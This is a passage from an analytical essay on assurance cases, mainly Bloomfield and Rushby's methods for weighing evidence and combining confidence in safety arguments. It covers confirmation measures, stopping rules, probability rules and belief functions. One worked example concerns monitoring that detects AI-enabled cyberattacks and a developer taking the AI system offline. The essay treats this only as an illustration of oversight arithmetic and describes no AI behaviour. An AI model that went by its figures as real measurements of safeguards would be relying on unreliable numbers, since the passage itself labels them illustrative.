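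The fuselage had the most holes of the named parts, but this measure of damage doesn't by itself show that "armour on the fuselage will best improve survival". Anyone who tries to justify that step has to ask how the counted planes differ from the rest. The counted planes all returned, so the table shows where a plane can take hits and still get home. Planes with heavy engine damage were missing from the count because they had crashed. Abraham Wald, one of the statisticians, advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

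A milder form of the same mistake occurs in testing. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the claim that a system "passed *N* tests" and point out that almost any system will eventually do so if failures along the way are ignored. The measured claim has to be that the system met *N* demands in a row without failing, and that the testers saw no other failures.

### Measuring how much the evidence contributed

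Let *C* be the useful claim and *E* the evidence. The assessor's confidence in the claim after seeing the evidence, *P*(*C* | *E*), can be high even when the evidence gives no support, because the assessor may already have believed the claim. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the safeguard against hazard B works, and they test it on a rig with a broken display that always reads "pass". They are still 90% confident after the test, since the display would have read "pass" even if the safeguard had been faulty.

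Confirmation measures are numbers for what the evidence itself contributed. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared confidence after the evidence with confidence before it:

$$\text{Keynes}(C,E) = \log \frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(C)}.$$

I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, compared how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

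$$\text{Good}(C,E) = \log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, Good's measure is also the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds on the claim, *P*(*C*)/(1 − *P*(*C*)). Both measures are positive when the evidence supports the claim, zero when it is irrelevant and negative when it is counterevidence. Good's measure has the practical advantage of making assessors consider what they would expect to see if the claim were false.

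Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an expert whose probability for a claim rises from 0.5 (neutral) to 0.9 (confident) after seeing the evidence. In base-10 logarithms, Keynes's measure is log(0.9/0.5) = log 1.8 ≈ 0.26. The odds rise from 1 to 9, so Good's measure is log 9 ≈ 0.95. The table compares this with three other cases.

| Case | Before | After | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
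| A neutral expert becomes confident | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| A confident expert becomes very confident | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| The rig that always reads "pass" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A card is an ace; the claim is that it is the ace of hearts | 1/52 | 1/4 | 1.11 | 1.23 |

Bloomfield and Rushby call the 0.26 "rather lukewarm", which seems unfair. Unlike Good's measure, Keynes's has a ceiling, because confidence can't exceed 100%. The ceiling is log 2, or about 0.30, when confidence starts at 0.5, and about 0.05 when it starts at 0.9. A fixed pass mark on Keynes's measure would therefore reject any evidence for a claim that people already had good reason to believe.

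In the first two rows, the measures also differ on which evidence is stronger. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this can happen but expect the measures to agree when confirmation is strong. They recommend looking at more than one measure and don't want any number to become a rigid criterion. Assessors can use rough categories or just ask themselves the questions behind the formulas.

Conversely, evidence can make a claim much more likely while leaving it probably false. Learning that a card drawn from a full deck is an ace makes it 13 times as likely to be the ace of hearts, but it is still probably a different ace. The ace of hearts is red, and knowing that the card is an ace doesn't help establish its colour. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require support for each part of a compound claim, here "ace" and "hearts". An assessor should look for high confidence in the claim as well as a large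 contribution from the evidence. There is a separate dispute about how much confidence is enough to treat the claim as true.

The same mathematics helps a team choose what to do next. If it already has evidence *E*₁, adding *E*₂ multiplies the odds on the claim by

$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1 \wedge C)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1 \wedge \neg C)}.$$

This factor is large when *E*₂ would be likely if the claim were true but unlikely if it were false. Suppose successful tests have made the engineers 90% confident that the safeguard works. A second round of similar tests would succeed 99% of the time if the safeguard works, and perhaps 90% of the time if it does not, since the tests would probably miss the same fault again. Success would therefore raise their confidence only to 91%. If a working safeguard would also pass an analysis of the program code 99% of the time, but a faulty one would pass only 20% of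 the time, a pass would raise their confidence to 98%.

All of this relies on people's judgements of probability, which are notoriously poor. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A person who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, but people asked about problems like this answer 85% on average. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that they are reporting how strongly the test supports the diagnosis, and that humans are naturally good at weighing evidence. Even if they are right, an assessor who answers the wrong question may correctly judge that the evidence is strong, then pass on a probability that is much too high to the next stage. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to state explicitly which quantity they mean and to apply Bayes' rule.

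### Knowing when to stop

Assurance 2.0 uses indefeasibility as the stopping rule for examining an argument. Developers and assessors can both stop once they are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Logic and confirmation measures do not show when to stop.

This rule is stricter than asking whether the case is persuasive, because a persuasive case may have an obvious hole that nobody has mentioned. Nobody can verify directly that a case meets the rule, since a team that hardly looked for objections may feel just as confident as one that looked for a year. Bloomfield and Rushby would judge the search for objections as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the method's track record and how diligently the team applied it rather than by the number of hazards found. An assessor of System S would therefore ask how the reviewers searched for defeaters, who they were and how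 much time they had. That seems the best test available, but it means that calling a case "indefeasible" is partly a judgement about the people who searched for objections.

### Checking the meaning of claims by computer

The graph check ignores wording, so Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, including Bloomfield and Rushby, developed software that takes some of the meaning into account (*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, 2024). Users record each statement as an object, a property and an environment. For example, in "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software of a small drone and the property is "fit for purpose".

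The software then translates the case into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that can handle rules with exceptions. It distinguishes a statement that it can prove false from one that it merely cannot prove true, which Bloomfield and colleagues match to the values "false" and "unsupported". A program called s(CASP) tries to derive the top claim. If it can't, it can derive the negation instead and print the reasons, including any unresolved defeaters. Murugesan and colleagues also use it to look for other faults:

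- Contradictions: the case describes the same object as having no vulnerabilities and as having residual security risks.
- Inadequate support: the drone software has to meet its intent, be correct and be innocuous, and the case does not establish the last of these.
- Incomplete coverage: every assessment of the drone should be finished, but nothing in the case states that the security assessment was.
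- Misapplied or clashing theories: the case leaves out evidence that a theory requires, or combines theories meant for different levels of rigour.

People have to supply the vocabulary and nearly all the rules. Suppose one of Tim's testimonials mentions a minor accident that never reached the official records. This contradicts the claim that he has had no accidents, but the program does not read the testimonial. It can detect the contradiction only if somebody has entered the accident as a property of Tim and written a rule that this property conflicts with having had no accidents. Language models can fill in some of the entries, although Murugesan and colleagues describe that support as limited.

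"Completeness" also has a narrow meaning here. The program checks only that every object on the author's list has a certain property. If the battery is missing from the list for System S, the check can pass even though the battery could catch fire.

Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who wrote and evaluated aviation and nuclear cases, but this feedback doesn't measure how many errors the program catches. An argument may still be unsound even if the program finds no errors in it. The program is probably most useful for large cases that change often, because people can write the rules once and rerun them on every new version.

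### Does deduction only move the uncertainty?

An author can easily turn an inductive step into a deductive one by adding the sideclaim "if these subclaims are true, the parent claim is true". This works for any subclaims, so making the step deductive in this way adds no information about the system.

A better sideclaim does not remove the uncertainty. "The list of hazards is complete" makes the main step for System S deductive, but the evidence for it might be that a competent team diligently used an accepted method, and competent teams sometimes miss hazards. All the uncertainty in the step from "A and B are gone" to "S is safe" has moved to the sideclaim and its evidence. Many good safety arguments also depend on inconclusive evidence, because engineers generalise from tests, past experience and similar systems, none of which guarantees anything about the next mission.

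Bloomfield and Rushby accept that uncertainty remains. They argue that every inductive step contains an "anonymous doubt", which they would rather name so that people can investigate it. In a later version of the argument, they go further and write that if the subclaims only strongly suggest the parent claim, either the step is fallacious or subclaims are missing.

The first reply is convincing when the sideclaim is specific. A reviewer who reads "the list of hazards is complete" knows to look for another hazard, and might find the battery. With a sideclaim such as "nothing else is relevant", the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. So the deductive form is useful to the extent that it produces sideclaims that someone could show to be wrong.

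The second reply is too strong. It is not fallacious to expect a safeguard that worked 500 times to work the next time, though no plausible extra premise makes this certain, because even a reliable safeguard can fail. The developers can instead change the conclusion. Given suitable assumptions about the tests, they can use a statistical theory to deduce that they should have a particular level of confidence in a particular failure rate. The step is then deductive because the claim is more modest, and the uncertainty is explicit in the claim.

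In practice, Bloomfield and Rushby are more flexible than this second reply suggests. They want arguments to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", and one of their examples ends with an inductive step. It uses expert judgements to estimate confidence in a reliability claim. The two doubts they identify are whether the judgements are valid and whether the experts would repeat them. They are not sure these are the only doubts, so they add a third entry called "other doubts" and leave the step inductive.

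How often such exceptions are necessary depends on how well people understand the system. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to work out afterwards why a system based on machine learning has the properties claimed for it, because such systems lack the structure and design that could supply the reasons. They mention the alternative of placing such a component in a larger design that requires very little trust in it.

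In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon doubts that formalising these arguments improves them enough to justify the expense, and warns that it could limit who can read them. Assurance 2.0 partly avoids this by keeping its claims in ordinary language, though the encoding for s(CASP) is closer to the kind of formalisation he means. His warning matters particularly at this stage because the person most likely to notice that a hazard is missing from the list for System S may be a battery engineer with no training in logic.

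## Estimating the strength of a sound argument with probabilities

Once assessors accept the argument for System S as sound, they can estimate how strongly to believe its top claim. This is the optional third stage in Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby published a new method for it in December 2025, after abandoning the two rules they had recommended.

The main reason to put a number on an argument's strength is that industries assure some components more strictly than others. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has Design Assurance Levels from A, for the most critical software, down to E. IEC 61508, for programmable electronic safety systems, has Safety Integrity Levels from 4 down to 1, and ISO 26262, for cars, has levels from D down to A. At Levels A to C of DO-178C, developers must write both high-level and low-level requirements for the software. At Level D they need only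 the high-level ones, so the argument must connect the program to the high-level requirements in one step instead of two. Both arguments can be sound, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect people to be less confident in the one-step argument. An estimate of how much less would help a developer judge whether the low-level requirements are worth their cost.

### Evidence and single steps

The calculation starts at the bottom of the argument. For each claim *C* that rests on evidence *E*, assessors estimate *P*(*C* | *E*), their confidence in the claim after seeing the evidence. They have already used confirmation measures to check whether the evidence contributed anything. Experts put a probability on each assumption. If the developers have accepted a concern, assessors can either ignore it, as they did when checking the logic, or estimate the probability that it will make no difference.

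In a step with one subclaim, the parent claim follows from the subclaim and the sideclaim together. The probability that both are true is

$$P(\text{subclaim} \wedge \text{sideclaim}) = P(\text{subclaim} \mid \text{sideclaim}) \times P(\text{sideclaim}).$$

Bloomfield and Rushby expect that the sideclaim usually has no bearing on whether the subclaim is true, so the first factor is simply confidence in the subclaim. Assessors who also have some doubt about the inference itself can multiply by a further factor *k*, which is normally 1:

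$$\text{conf(parent)} = k \times \text{conf(subclaim)} \times \text{conf(sideclaim)}.$$

With 80% for the subclaim, 90% for the sideclaim and a *k* of 0.95, confidence in the parent claim is 68.4%.

### The two earlier rules

Steps with several subclaims are harder. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby reasoned that a deductive step needs all its subclaims to be true, and that the probability of several independent statements all being true is the product of their probabilities. This is the product rule:

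$$\text{conf(parent)} = \text{conf}(S_1) \times \text{conf}(S_2) \times \dots \times \text{conf}(S_n).$$

They also imagined a version in words, in which somewhere between 15 and 25 subclaims of "high" confidence would multiply to "medium".

The sum-of-doubts rule does not assume independence. If the step is sound and the parent claim is nevertheless false, at least one subclaim must be false. The probability of that is never more than the subclaims' separate doubts added together, so

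$$\text{doubt(parent)} \leq \min\left(1,\ \text{doubt}(S_1) + \dots + \text{doubt}(S_n)\right).$$

In both rules, the sideclaim counts as one more subclaim.

Applied all the way up a case, the product rule multiplies the confidences at the bottom of the diagram, regardless of how the argument connects them. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts in the same way. Every new item with any doubt attached lowers the result, so deleting a whole branch of evidence *raises* confidence in the top claim, as Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out in 2024. Their defence at the time was that deleting a branch normally leaves a step that is no longer deductive, so somebody has to repair the argument and reassess the evidence, and can override the calculated value where it looks wrong. Careful people would do this, but the assessment would then depend on their judgement rather than on the formula.

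The effect is large even in small arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied both rules to a fragment with seven uncertain components and found that each component needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole fragment to reach 95%. It also observed that more thorough cases tend to score lower because they contain more claims.

Complete cases are much bigger than that. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) reports the sizes of six published cases, which had 110 pieces of evidence on average. If a top claim depended on 110 independent pieces of evidence, and the assessors were 99% confident in what each one showed, the product rule would give 33% confidence in the top claim and the sum of doubts would give zero. To reach 95% with the product rule, the assessors would need about 99.95% confidence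 in every piece.

The arithmetic is correct. If 110 independent statements each have a 1% chance of being false, there is about a two in three chance that at least one of them is. However, as with the failed test of the safeguard, one false subclaim does not make the parent claim false. The result is therefore a lower bound on the confidence people should have, and it can be far too low when several subclaims support the same parent in overlapping ways.

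In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their earlier paper saying that they no longer recommended the two rules for general use. They still consider the rules useful for warning of a weak subclaim, because both are highly sensitive to one.

### Counting the concerns that each subclaim eliminates

The new method starts with why an argument has several subclaims. The subclaims might deal with different circumstances, or with the same circumstances in different ways, and the two require different calculations.

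A scenario is a way the world could be that is consistent with the assumptions of the case, and each scenario has a subjective probability. A concern about a claim is a scenario in which the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby draw the concerns about a parent claim as dots in a rectangle of area 1, and each subclaim as a shape covering the concerns it eliminates. The area of each shape is the confidence that the subclaim provides, and the area that the shapes cover together is the confidence in the parent claim.

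Take the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing supports it, and so does static analysis. The area that the two cover together is the sum of their areas minus the overlap, which would otherwise count twice. If the two methods are independent, static analysis covers the same fraction of the tested area as it does of the whole rectangle, so the overlap is the product of their confidences. Writing *c* for confidence and *d* for doubt,

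$$\text{conf(parent)} = c_1 + c_2 - c_1 c_2 = 1 - d_1 d_2.$$

The diversity rule, or product of doubts, multiplies the doubts left by each line of support. If assessors have 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence is 99.5%. A second line of support therefore increases confidence, which it did not do under the old rules.

The result depends on how much the concerns eliminated by each subclaim overlap, which nobody can measure. Two subclaims at 49% each give 74% if they are independent, 49% if they eliminate exactly the same concerns, and 98% if they eliminate entirely different ones.

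In the containment rule, one subclaim eliminates everything that the others do and more, so the others add nothing:

$$\text{conf(parent)} = \max(c_1, \dots, c_n).$$

The covered area cannot be smaller than the largest single shape, so that shape's area is also the lowest possible value for diverse support. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for the containment rule except as a cautious estimate when nobody can justify assuming independence.

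The partition rule applies when each subclaim deals with its own separate part of the rectangle, such as a hazard, a component or an operating condition. Each part has a weight *w*, its share of the total concern, and the weights add up to 1. Confidence in each subclaim, *c*′, now refers only to its own part:

$$\text{conf(parent)} = w_1 c'_1 + w_2 c'_2 + \dots + w_n c'_n.$$

Bloomfield and Rushby's example has two hazards but three parts, because the hazards might also occur together. Assessors attribute 60% of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30% to the second alone and 10% to everything else. Their confidence in the corresponding subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. They are 99% confident in the sideclaim that the parts are separate and complete, and multiplying by this gives 89.6%.

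Finally, the subclaims may be stages in a sequence, each of which depends on the success of the ones before it. The cumulative rule multiplies conditional probabilities:

$$\text{conf(parent)} = P(S_1) \times P(S_2 \mid S_1) \times P(S_3 \mid S_1 \wedge S_2).$$

This differs from the old product rule only in using the probability that each stage succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network for subclaims that depend on each other in more complicated ways.

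The table applies all these rules to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Mean (equal partition) | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Weighted partition | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
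| Containment | the largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Diversity | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

The chain uses 0.89 for the second subclaim given the first, and 0.95 for the third given both. Bloomfield and Rushby swap 0.85 and 0.8 in their weighted sum, which as printed comes to 0.86. Their stated result of 0.865 is correct if the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 apply to the subclaims in order.

The same three numbers can therefore give a confidence anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997. Most of this spread comes from how the subclaims support the parent claim, not from how independent they are. If the parent is false whenever any one subclaim is false, confidence in it cannot exceed confidence in the weakest subclaim, so it lies between 0.55 and 0.8. If any one subclaim would be enough by itself, confidence is at least 0.9. A weighted average falls between the weakest and the strongest subclaim, here 0.8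 and 0.9. These ranges meet only at their ends, so an assessor who misjudges how the subclaims support the parent will get a misleading answer even from careful estimates.

This choice is easy to get wrong because the logical diagram looks the same in every case. Assessors checking soundness join the subclaims with "and", whether the step is a partition, a chain or a pair of diverse methods. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the probability rule for diverse methods behaves more like "or". They defend the difference by saying that assessors check soundness to decide whether a claim is true and estimate its probability to decide how strongly to believe it.

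### Detecting an attack and taking an AI system offline

One of their examples comes from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The parent claim is that the developers will detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the AI system offline within a week. It has three subclaims:

- Detection: monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- Revision: the developers update the safety case within five days of detection.
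- Removal: the developers take the system offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

The confidences are 48%, 81% and 56%. They are illustrative, and no real monitoring team has been assessed. The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero. The product is

$$0.48 \times 0.81 \times 0.56 \approx 0.218,$$

or 21.8%.

The subclaims form a chain, since a fast shutdown procedure is no help if nobody notices the attack. Diversity and averaging would therefore be the wrong rules. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the subclaims' wording is already conditional (the five days for revision start at detection, for example) and conclude that the earlier product is exact in this case, not an approximation.

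The chain rule gives the exact probability that all three stages meet their own deadlines. The parent claim could be more likely than that, because detection in two days followed by revision in three would still leave time to meet the weekly limit. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* similarly notes that time saved at one stage can be used at another. It also notes that the three stages may share a budget and a team. The chain rule still applies in that case, provided that whoever estimates the 81% imagines a team that has just detected an attack on time, rather than an average team on an average day.

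### Checking the new rules on small cases

The checks below are independent analysis. Some of the figures are Bloomfield and Rushby's, but the conclusions are not.

The first concerns the sideclaim in the example of testing and static analysis, which states that the two methods are adequately diverse and independent. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that assessors are 90% confident in it. They multiply this by 99.5% to get about 89.5%, and conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and slightly lower than the 90% from static analysis alone. A team that had used both methods could therefore raise its score by leaving out the static analysis. With these figures, adding static analysis to testing raises the score only if confidence in the sideclaim is above about 95.5%.

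The trouble is that multiplying by the sideclaim assumes the whole step is worthless if the sideclaim is false. If the two methods turn out to overlap, the team still has its tests. The containment rule gives 95% for that situation, so a better estimate is

$$0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.95 \approx 0.99.$$

This would be too generous if the sideclaim also covered something more basic, such as that both methods examined the right version of the program. Simple multiplication is reasonable for the sideclaim "the list of hazards is complete", because nobody should rely on the argument for System S if that is false. Before choosing between the two calculations, assessors should ask how much support would remain without the sideclaim.

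The diversity rule can also be too optimistic, because it counts the assessors' initial confidence twice. Suppose engineers are already 80% confident that the program has no unreachable code, because they know how the programmers work. Successful tests alone would raise this to 95%, and a clean static analysis alone would raise it to 90%. In terms of odds, they start at 4 to 1. Testing takes them to 19 to 1, which multiplies the odds by 4.75, and static analysis takes them to 9 to 1, which multiplies them by 2.25. If the two kinds of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true, then together they give

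$$4 \times 4.75 \times 2.25 = 42.75,$$

or 97.7% confidence. The diversity rule gives 99.5%, which leaves less than a quarter of the doubt that should remain.

The broken test rig that always reads "pass" is the extreme case of this problem, because its result leaves engineers at the 90% confidence they started with. If a genuine test would raise their confidence to 95%, the diversity rule combines that 95% with the rig's 90% and gives 99.5%, although the rig contributed nothing. Assessors who have used confirmation measures should already have rejected the rig. However, they use those measures only to decide whether to admit evidence to the argument, so the numbers remain uncorrected for evidence that contributes a little.

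The published version leaves out initial confidence because it treats the whole rectangle as doubt. A simple repair is to start with only the initial doubt, which fits the idea of eliminating concerns rather well. The engineers with 80% initial confidence start with 20% doubt. Testing removes three quarters of it and static analysis removes half of what remains, so the doubt left is 20% × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5%. This gives 97.5% confidence, very close to the answer from Bayes' rule.

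The partition rule needs the most care, because hazards are the obvious thing to apply it to. Suppose the developers of System S have added the battery fire to their list as hazard C, and assessors are 90% confident that each of the three hazards is gone. The mean is 90%. But the top claim is that S is safe, and one remaining hazard is enough to make that false. If the three judgements are independent, the probability that all three hazards are gone is

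$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729,$$

or 72.9%. With 20 such hazards the mean would still be 90%, while the probability that all of them are gone would be about 12%.

Averaging is right when each scenario falls in exactly one part. Suppose every mission brings exactly one of the three hazards, and the claim is that S will get through its next mission safely. If S has a 90% chance of coping with whichever hazard it meets, the claim has a 90% chance of being true. Averaging would also be right for the claim that S is safe if S could have at most one flaw and the weights gave the likelihood of finding it in each place. But a real system can have several flaws at once, and a scenario in which hazards A and B both remain belongs to two parts of the rectangle.

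The two readings give different figures for Bloomfield and Rushby's own hazard example. Their assessors are 80% confident that the system can cope with the cases outside the first two parts, including both hazards at once. If that means a 20% chance that it can't, then nobody should be more than 80% confident that the system is safe, whether or not the subclaims are independent. The weighted average of 90.5% is better understood as the share of the risk that the developers can expect to have dealt with, which is useful to know but is not the probability that the claim is true.

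The new rules also leave one of the old complaints partly unresolved, because they change the calculation only where a step has several subclaims. Where a step has a single subclaim, confidence in the subclaim is still multiplied by confidence in the sideclaim. Ten such steps in a row, each with 99% confidence in its sideclaim, therefore reduce confidence by almost 10%. An author who spells out ten small steps can still score lower than one who makes a single large leap and is overconfident about it.

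### What the numbers are for

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the new method as "an additional tool" and keep the search for objections and the check on soundness as the main tests. They list four uses for it: supplementing the logical assessment, comparing one argument with another, seeing how effort is distributed across an argument, and weighing the cost of more evidence against the risk. They do not offer the result as a measurement of safety, and in 2024 they wrote that the absolute values from their earlier rules "carry little significance".

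They recognise that numbers can do harm as well as good. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, they note, people interpreted the words "fair chance" differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure. But before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too favourable, while engineers had serious worries about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

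Using the results only to compare arguments removes some of the difficulty, since an assessor who is consistently a little too confident may still rank two arguments for the same system correctly. The assessor still needs to choose the right rule, because the ranking can depend on it. For example, if one argument has subclaims at 99% and 70% and another has both at 88%, the second scores higher under the product rule (77% to 69%), but the first scores higher under the diversity rule (99.7% to 98.6%).

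Decisions about where to direct effort are just as sensitive. Suppose a team has the budget to halve the doubt about one of the three subclaims in the earlier table. The next table gives the resulting confidence in the parent claim for each choice.

| Rule | Before | Improve the first (0.9 to 0.95) | Improve the second (0.85 to 0.925) | Improve the third (0.8 to 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.612 | 0.646 | 0.666 | 0.689 |
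| Weighted partition | 0.865 | 0.890 | 0.888 | 0.885 |
| Containment | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.9 |
| Diversity | 0.997 | 0.9985 | 0.9985 | 0.9985 |

If the parent claim depends on all three subclaims, the team should work on the weakest. If the subclaims form a partition with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it should work on the strongest, which covers half the risk. Under containment, improving the weakest achieves nothing, and under diversity, the choice makes no difference. A team that uses one rule for every argument may therefore spend its budget on the wrong subclaim, even if it never looks at the absolute value of the estimate.

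Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rules on a step when it is unclear how the subclaims relate, and investigating further if the result changes much. This may be the most valuable part of estimating the probabilities. A team that has to decide whether testing and static analysis would miss the same faults, or whether two hazards can occur together, will learn something about the system whatever the resulting estimate.

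This modest role is in some tension with their formula for overall risk, which needs an absolute probability that the argument is correct. Anyone who takes that probability from the third stage is using that stage for more than comparison. In the earlier example of a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, lowering confidence from 99.5% to 97.7% raises the overall rate from about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

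## Combining support and objection in one calculation with belief functions

Belief-function methods let assessors calculate with an argument that still contains objections. Their defenders point out that evidence about real systems often conflicts, and that people can't always resolve the conflict before they have to decide. For example, the safeguard against hazard B might work in every laboratory test and then fail once in the field for reasons nobody can explain. An assessor who is only allowed to score a positive argument would have nothing to report at that stage, but one using belief functions could report how much of the evidence supports the safeguard, how much counts against it and how much remains open.

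Keeping the open part separate matters because not knowing whether a claim is true differs from believing it false. Suppose one assessor has never seen the safeguard tested, and another has watched it fail half of its tests. Both might put the chance that it works next time at 50%, but the first needs some tests and the second needs a better safeguard.

There is also a psychological argument for judging both support and objection. *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments* (Ayoub, Chang and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The people who wrote and reviewed the Nimrod's safety case assumed that it was safe because of its past success, and they missed the design flaws that later caused the loss of an aircraft. Telling reviewers to look only for faults could bias them the other way. Ayoub and colleagues therefore ask for two judgements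 on each piece of evidence, how far it is sufficient and how far it is insufficient, and treat the remainder as uncertainty. They combine the judgements with a formula because people are bad at combining many uncertain sources in their heads.

### Belief, plausibility and Dempster's rule

In Dempster-Shafer theory, an assessor divides one unit of belief mass, written *m*, among sets of possibilities. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this with a noisy sensor that has to tell whether a signal light is red, yellow or green. Suppose the readings justify a mass of 0.5 for "red", 0.3 for "red or yellow" and 0.2 for "any of the three". Belief in a statement is the total mass of everything that implies it, and plausibility is one minus belief in its negation:

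$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \text{Pl}(A) = 1 - \text{Bel}(\neg A).$$

Belief in "red or yellow" is therefore 0.8. Belief in "yellow" is zero because no mass is assigned to yellow alone, but its plausibility is 0.5 because half of the mass is assigned to sets that include yellow.

A safety claim has just two possibilities, so there are only three masses: "safe", "unsafe" and "don't know". Suppose one source gives 0.8 to "safe" and 0.2 to "don't know", while a second, independent source gives 0.6 to "unsafe" and 0.4 to "don't know". Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from the first source by each mass from the second:

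| | Second source: unsafe (0.6) | Second source: don't know (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| First source: safe (0.8) | contradiction, 0.48 | safe, 0.32 |
| First source: don't know (0.2) | unsafe, 0.12 | don't know, 0.08 |

A system cannot be both safe and unsafe, so the rule discards the 0.48 and divides the other products by the remaining 0.52. This gives a belief of about 0.62 that the system is safe and 0.23 that it is unsafe, with 0.15 undecided. The plausibility that it is safe is about 0.77, the sum of the safe and undecided values.

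If neither source gives any mass to "unsafe", there is no conflict and the combined belief in "safe" is 1 − *u*₁*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the masses the two sources give to "don't know". Bloomfield and Rushby's diversity rule uses the same arithmetic. The two approaches differ when either source gives some mass to "unsafe".

In 1984 Lotfi Zadeh showed how the rule can go wrong when sources disagree strongly. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards everything else as conflict and scales 0.0001 up to 1. The combined result is therefore 100% belief in a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

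Ayoub and colleagues use Dempster's rule but consider themselves unaffected by this problem, because their three categories are not independent alternatives. With only "safe" and "unsafe" to choose between, there is no third diagnosis that the rule could select just because the sources disagree about the other two. However, a milder version of the problem remains. If one source assigns 99% to "safe" and the other assigns 99% to "unsafe", with 1% "don't know" each, the rule leaves only 0.5% undecided, although the assessor has good reason to be puzzled.

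Yager's rule instead adds the conflict to "don't know". Dubois and Prade's rule assigns it to "one or the other", which is the same as "don't know" when there are only two possibilities. Mixing takes a weighted average of the sources' masses. The table gives the masses for "safe", "unsafe" and "don't know", in that order.

| Rule | 0.8 safe against 0.6 unsafe | 0.99 safe against 0.99 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
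| Dempster | 0.62, 0.23, 0.15 | 0.4975, 0.4975, 0.005 |
| Yager | 0.32, 0.12, 0.56 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 |
| Mixing, equal weights | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 |

In this example, the choice of rule alone determines whether the result is 0.62 or 0.32, and an assessor might accept a system at the higher value but reject it at the lower one. Bloomfield and Rushby see the number of competing rules as a sign that the theory's users have not agreed on how to apply it.

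### Opinions and how much evidence they rest on

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, uses a similar division. An opinion about a claim consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d*, uncertainty *u* and a base rate *a*. The first three add up to 1, and the base rate is the probability somebody would give the claim without any evidence. Jøsang draws opinions as points in a triangle whose corners are complete belief, complete disbelief and complete uncertainty. In slides on the subject, Heimdahl (2015) places standard logic along the bottom edge, between disbelief and belief.

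Opinions can come from counts. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W},$$

where the constant *W*, usually 2, sets how fast uncertainty shrinks. Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. Its parameters are α = *r* + *aW* and β = *s* + (1 − *a*)*W*, and its mean is *b* + *au*. Three assessors with a base rate of 0.5 could have the same mean and very different opinions:

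| Tests of the safeguard | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 pass, 1 failure | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 500 passes, 500 failures | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

The curve is flat in the first row and a narrow spike in the last. Probability theory can represent the same difference with a distribution over the safeguard's success rate, so subjective logic adds no new information. It is attractive because people can combine opinions step by step with fixed operations and still see the uncertainty at every claim.

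### What happens to several subclaims

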